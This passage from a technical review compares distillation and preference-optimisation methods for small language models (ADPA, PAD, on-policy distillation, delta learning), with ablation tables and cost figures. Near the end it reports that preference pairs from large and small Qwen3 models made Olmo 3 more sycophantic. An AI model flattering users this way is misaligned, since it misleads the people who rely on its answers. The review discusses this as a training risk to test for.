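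In the ablations, Gao and colleagues removed one part of a method at a time and compared the result with the full version on AlpacaEval. A score of 50% would mean the removed part made no difference.

| Part removed | Danube3 500M | Danube2 1.8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCKD, with an SFT teacher instead of a DPO one | 48.2% | 35.6% | 39.1% |
| DCKD, without the rejected answers | 40.3% | 39.9% | 37.9% |
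| ADPA, without the teacher from before DPO | 31.6% | 36.6% | 46.2% |

The earlier copy of the teacher mattered most to the smallest student and least to the largest. A 500M model may be unable to imitate all of a 7B model's behaviour but still able to learn the changes DPO made to that behaviour. This explanation is tentative because the comparison covered only three students and two teachers.

The best evidence that a more detailed signal helps comes from students trained with PPO on rewards from the same two versions of the teacher. These students won 27.7% of comparisons against the ADPA model when they received one reward at the end of each answer, and 40.0% when they received a reward for each token they wrote. ADPA also scores tokens the student could have written but didn't. PPO is harder to run well, though, so ADPA's advantage over it may not be due to the signal alone.

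Gao and colleagues argue that ADPA works because the student trains on its own text, which is what it will encounter in use. When the student trained on the chosen answers instead, its win rate against standard ADPA was only 30.6%, and training on the teacher's answers did no better. But training on the dataset's rejected answers gave a win rate of 49.1%, even though the student didn't write those either. Perhaps text with mistakes helps because it gives the teacher something to correct.

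### Preference-Aligned Distillation

A teacher can also convey how much better one answer is than another, without commenting on each token. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Nuanced Preferences*, call their version Preference-Aligned Distillation (PAD). The student writes four answers to each prompt. Both models score each answer by its average log-probability per token, as SimPO does. The scores then give a probability for each of the 24 possible rankings $\tau$ of the four answers:

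$$p(\tau) = \prod_{i=1}^{4} \frac{e^{\beta r(y^{(i)})}}{\sum_{j=i}^{4} e^{\beta r(y^{(j)})}},$$

where $y^{(i)}$ is the answer in place $i$. The student trains to match the teacher's probabilities for all the rankings. With only two answers, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. At the $\beta$ of 10 that Gu and colleagues used, a lead of 0.1 in the teacher's score means a 73% preference, and a lead of 0.5 means 99%. DPO would give both pairs the same label.

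Log-probability is a poor measure of quality, however. A teacher gives "pros and cons" a higher probability than "cons and pros" simply because it is the more common phrase. To correct for this, Gu and colleagues also show the teacher all the answers as a multiple-choice question and record the probability $p_{\mathrm{sel}}$ that it picks each one. The corrected score is

$$\hat r(y) = 0.2\, r(y) + 0.8 \log p_{\mathrm{sel}}(y).$$

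The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with a Llama 70B model as the judge.

| Training | Gemma 2 2B, taught by Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.2 3B, taught by Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting student | 39.5% | 27.8% |
| Ordinary distillation | 41.7% | 29.1% |
| DPO on the teacher's preferences | 43.8% | 31.4% |
| SimPO on the teacher's preferences | 44.9% | 32.7% |
| PAD | 49.6% | 33.6% |
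| Teacher | 55.3% | 37.0% |

Most of PAD's advantage comes from the multiple-choice question. PAD reached only 41.6% on the Gemma student without it, below DPO. A simpler version that kept the question but learned only the teacher's top ranking reached 46.1%, and matching the teacher's whole distribution added another 3.5 points.

The choice of teacher mattered far more than the method. With Gemma 2 9B as the teacher, the Llama student reached 49.4% under DPO and 52.0% under PAD, a difference of 2.6 points. Changing the teacher made a difference of 18 points under DPO.

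### How Alibaba and Mistral train their small models

Alibaba's largest Qwen3 models go through four stages after pretraining: SFT on long reasoning, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, further SFT that adds a mode without visible reasoning, and general reinforcement learning, which includes rewards from a model trained on human preferences. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and the 30B-A3B model skip this sequence. They learn preferred behaviour by imitating larger models instead, first by training on answers those models wrote. Then they generate their own answers and are trained to match the next-token probabilities of a 32B or 235B teacher, which is called on-policy distillation.

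The report compares this second phase with reinforcement learning on an 8B model. Both runs started from the same checkpoint and used only mathematics and programming problems.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 55.0 | 42.8 | 92.4 | 42.0 | 55.6 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 94.8 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
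| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 97.0 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation did better than reinforcement learning on every test and used a tenth of the computation. The Qwen team also argues that distillation widened the range of problems the model could solve. With 64 attempts per problem, the share solved at least once rose from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025, while reinforcement learning left both unchanged. Each test has 30 problems, so each gain is one extra problem.

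The comparison is strong evidence for distillation when a good teacher already exists. It does not test preference optimisation, because the problems had checkable answers. The report also gives no such comparison for the smaller models. Alibaba used distillation again for its small Qwen3-VL models (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

*Ministral 3* (2026) describes Mistral models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters that are distilled during SFT by learning from a larger model's probabilities. All three sizes then go through online DPO, in which the model writes two answers and a reward model ranks them. Mistral found that online DPO improved alignment significantly over both SFT and DPO on fixed pairs, but published no breakdown by size.

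The 3B model needed distillation most. Plain SFT on reasoning made it wordy and repetitive, and it sometimes never stopped writing. Distillation, which trained it on a larger reasoning model's probabilities, reduced these faults and made the later reinforcement learning more stable.

### Strong gains from weak pairs

All these methods assume a teacher that is better than the student. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose that DPO doesn't need one, as long as the chosen answer is better than the rejected one. In their first experiment, they removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. SFT on the remaining chosen answers lowered Llama 3.2 3B's average on eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, but DPO on the pairs raised it to 59.0. For Llama 3.1 8B, SFT lowered the average from 63.9 to 56.1 and DPO raised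 it to 64.5, a gain half as large as the smaller model's.

In a toy experiment, DPO pushed the 3B Llama model far beyond its training examples because the preference pairs showed whether to use more or fewer bold headings, but not when to stop. The model originally averaged 5.9 headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which three headings were preferred to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. Reversing the preference cut the average to 1.1.

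In the main experiment, Geng and colleagues trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B on pairs of answers from two small models, always treating the answer from the larger of the two as better. The table gives averages over eleven tests.

| Preference pairs | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Tülu 3 8B after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
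| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Several, up to 72B | 63.0 |

Preference pairs from a 3B and a 1.5B model worked as well as the original data, which relied on much larger models and about $10,000 of labelling by GPT-4o. This is partly less surprising because the 3B Qwen model, which matches Tülu on average, is far better at competition mathematics (63.1% against 31.2%). The 1.5B model gives a cleaner test on school mathematics because it was weaker than Tülu there, solving 66.2% of the problems against Tülu's 76.0%. Training on the smaller model's answers still raised Tülu to 79.8%.

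Geng and colleagues then made 21 datasets, one from each pairing of seven Qwen2.5 models. Gains grew with the difference in quality between the two answers, up to a difference of about 0.55 on a five-point scale, and then levelled off. The quality of the chosen answers also mattered, but only until they were about as good as the student's own. Training made the student worse on two datasets, which used the 72B model's answers as the chosen ones and the 32B or 14B model's as the rejected ones. Both the chosen and rejected answers became less probable during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was suppressing good behaviour the student had not yet learned.

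They also prove a version of the result for a simple classifier, whose accuracy depends on the angle between its weights and the ideal ones. Let the cosines of those angles be $\alpha_0$ for the student, $\alpha_c$ for the better teacher and $\alpha_r$ for the worse. Training on the two teachers' labels can improve the student if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, n,$$

where $n$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. Two poor teachers with cosines of 0.2 and 0.1 can improve a student at 0.8, provided that $n$ is below 0.045. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors rarely line up that well, so most pairs of teachers qualify. Language models trained on similar text may share more of their errors than the proof supposes.

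In a later study, *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 students on pairs of correct and wrong answers. The correct answers were verified and came from a strong teacher, and only the source of the wrong ones varied. Wrong answers from smaller models always worked better than the student's own. For a 14B student, replacing its own wrong answers with those of a 1B Llama model raised its programming score from 59.7% to 63.3%. A student's own wrong answers often closely resemble the correct one, and such pairs are the most prone to likelihood displacement. The smallest student had 7 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show whether a 1B student would benefit from the wrong answers of an even weaker model.

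### Whether distillation shows a capacity limit

The 1B Llama student scored 3.40 after DPO and 4.02 after ADPA+. Distillation adds no parameters, so the student's size can't have been what held it at 3.40. Gao and colleagues, however, reason that small models gain little from DPO because their capacity is limited, and that a teacher makes up for this. The 3B Llama student in Gu and colleagues' experiments is stronger evidence against this explanation, since DPO took it to 31.4% with one teacher and 49.4% with another.

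The improvement shows that the earlier result was not the best these students could do, but it doesn't quite mean they had capacity to spare. A richer signal can lead a model to make a better compromise within the same limits. For example, the one-parameter policy that had to choose between short and long answers did better under RLHF than under DPO, though it was just as limited.

If size imposes a real limit on small models, even the best supervision won't raise them past it. The ADPA+ results seem to fit this pattern, with the share of the gap closed rising from 7% at 500M to 59% at 7B. PAD closed about 64% of the gap on AlpacaEval with a 2B student and 63% with a 3B one. Neither set of figures isolates the effect of size, because the tests, starting models and teachers all differed.

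*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) offers some evidence that a teacher can be too large for a small student. It ranks teachers by how well their training signal points the student towards correct answers. A 1.7B Qwen3 student got the most useful signal on one dataset from an 8B teacher, whereas a 0.6B student did better with a copy of itself that had seen a correct solution. The paper attributes this to the larger teacher's reasoning being too unlike the small student's own. *Ministral 3* similarly reports that a stronger teacher did not produce a stronger student in pretraining, but that stronger teachers kept helping after pretraining.

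The student's starting point may explain some of these failures better than its size does. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026), students learned mathematics from a teacher's correct answers. DPO did worse than SFT for the students that initially assigned those answers the lowest probability, including Gemma 2 2B. A round of SFT before DPO fixed the problem, so these students were not too small for DPO to work.

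### Cost, access and inherited faults

Distillation takes little compute only if the teacher has already been trained. ADPA requires a DPO run on the larger model before the student's training can begin. The teacher versions from before and after DPO then each score the student's answers once, and Gao and colleagues store the results for the 50 most likely tokens. They could then train students of up to 1.8B parameters on four consumer graphics cards.

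On-policy distillation requires the teacher to run throughout training, because the student keeps generating new text and the teacher's feedback on it can't be computed in advance. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a model for school mathematics, notes that using DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher would require at least one extra server. The model's developers instead used only reinforcement learning, which took 13,109 GPU-hours and cost about $26,000.

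Most of these methods also need the teacher's probabilities, which the owners of closed models often withhold. ADPA further requires both models to use the same tokeniser, because it compares them token by token. *CTPD* (2026) removes this restriction by matching stretches of characters instead. Delta learning needs only the text of two models' answers, so it is the easiest to use with a closed model, if the terms of use allow it. Generating the chosen answers with a 3B model took about 6% as much computation as the original Tülu 3 recipe.

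A student model can inherit its teacher's faults. A teacher's bias runs the same way in every example, so it doesn't cancel out as isolated labelling errors may. For example, a student trained using PAD without its multiple-choice correction learned some of its teacher's bias towards common phrases. Gao and colleagues warn that ADPA depends on a well-aligned teacher.

Delta learning carries a version of the same risk, because the student learns every consistent difference between the two models that produced the pairs, wanted or not. Pairs of this kind, from a large and a small Qwen3 model, made Olmo 3 more sycophantic. A developer who uses such pairs should test for behaviours that the larger model has and the smaller one lacks.
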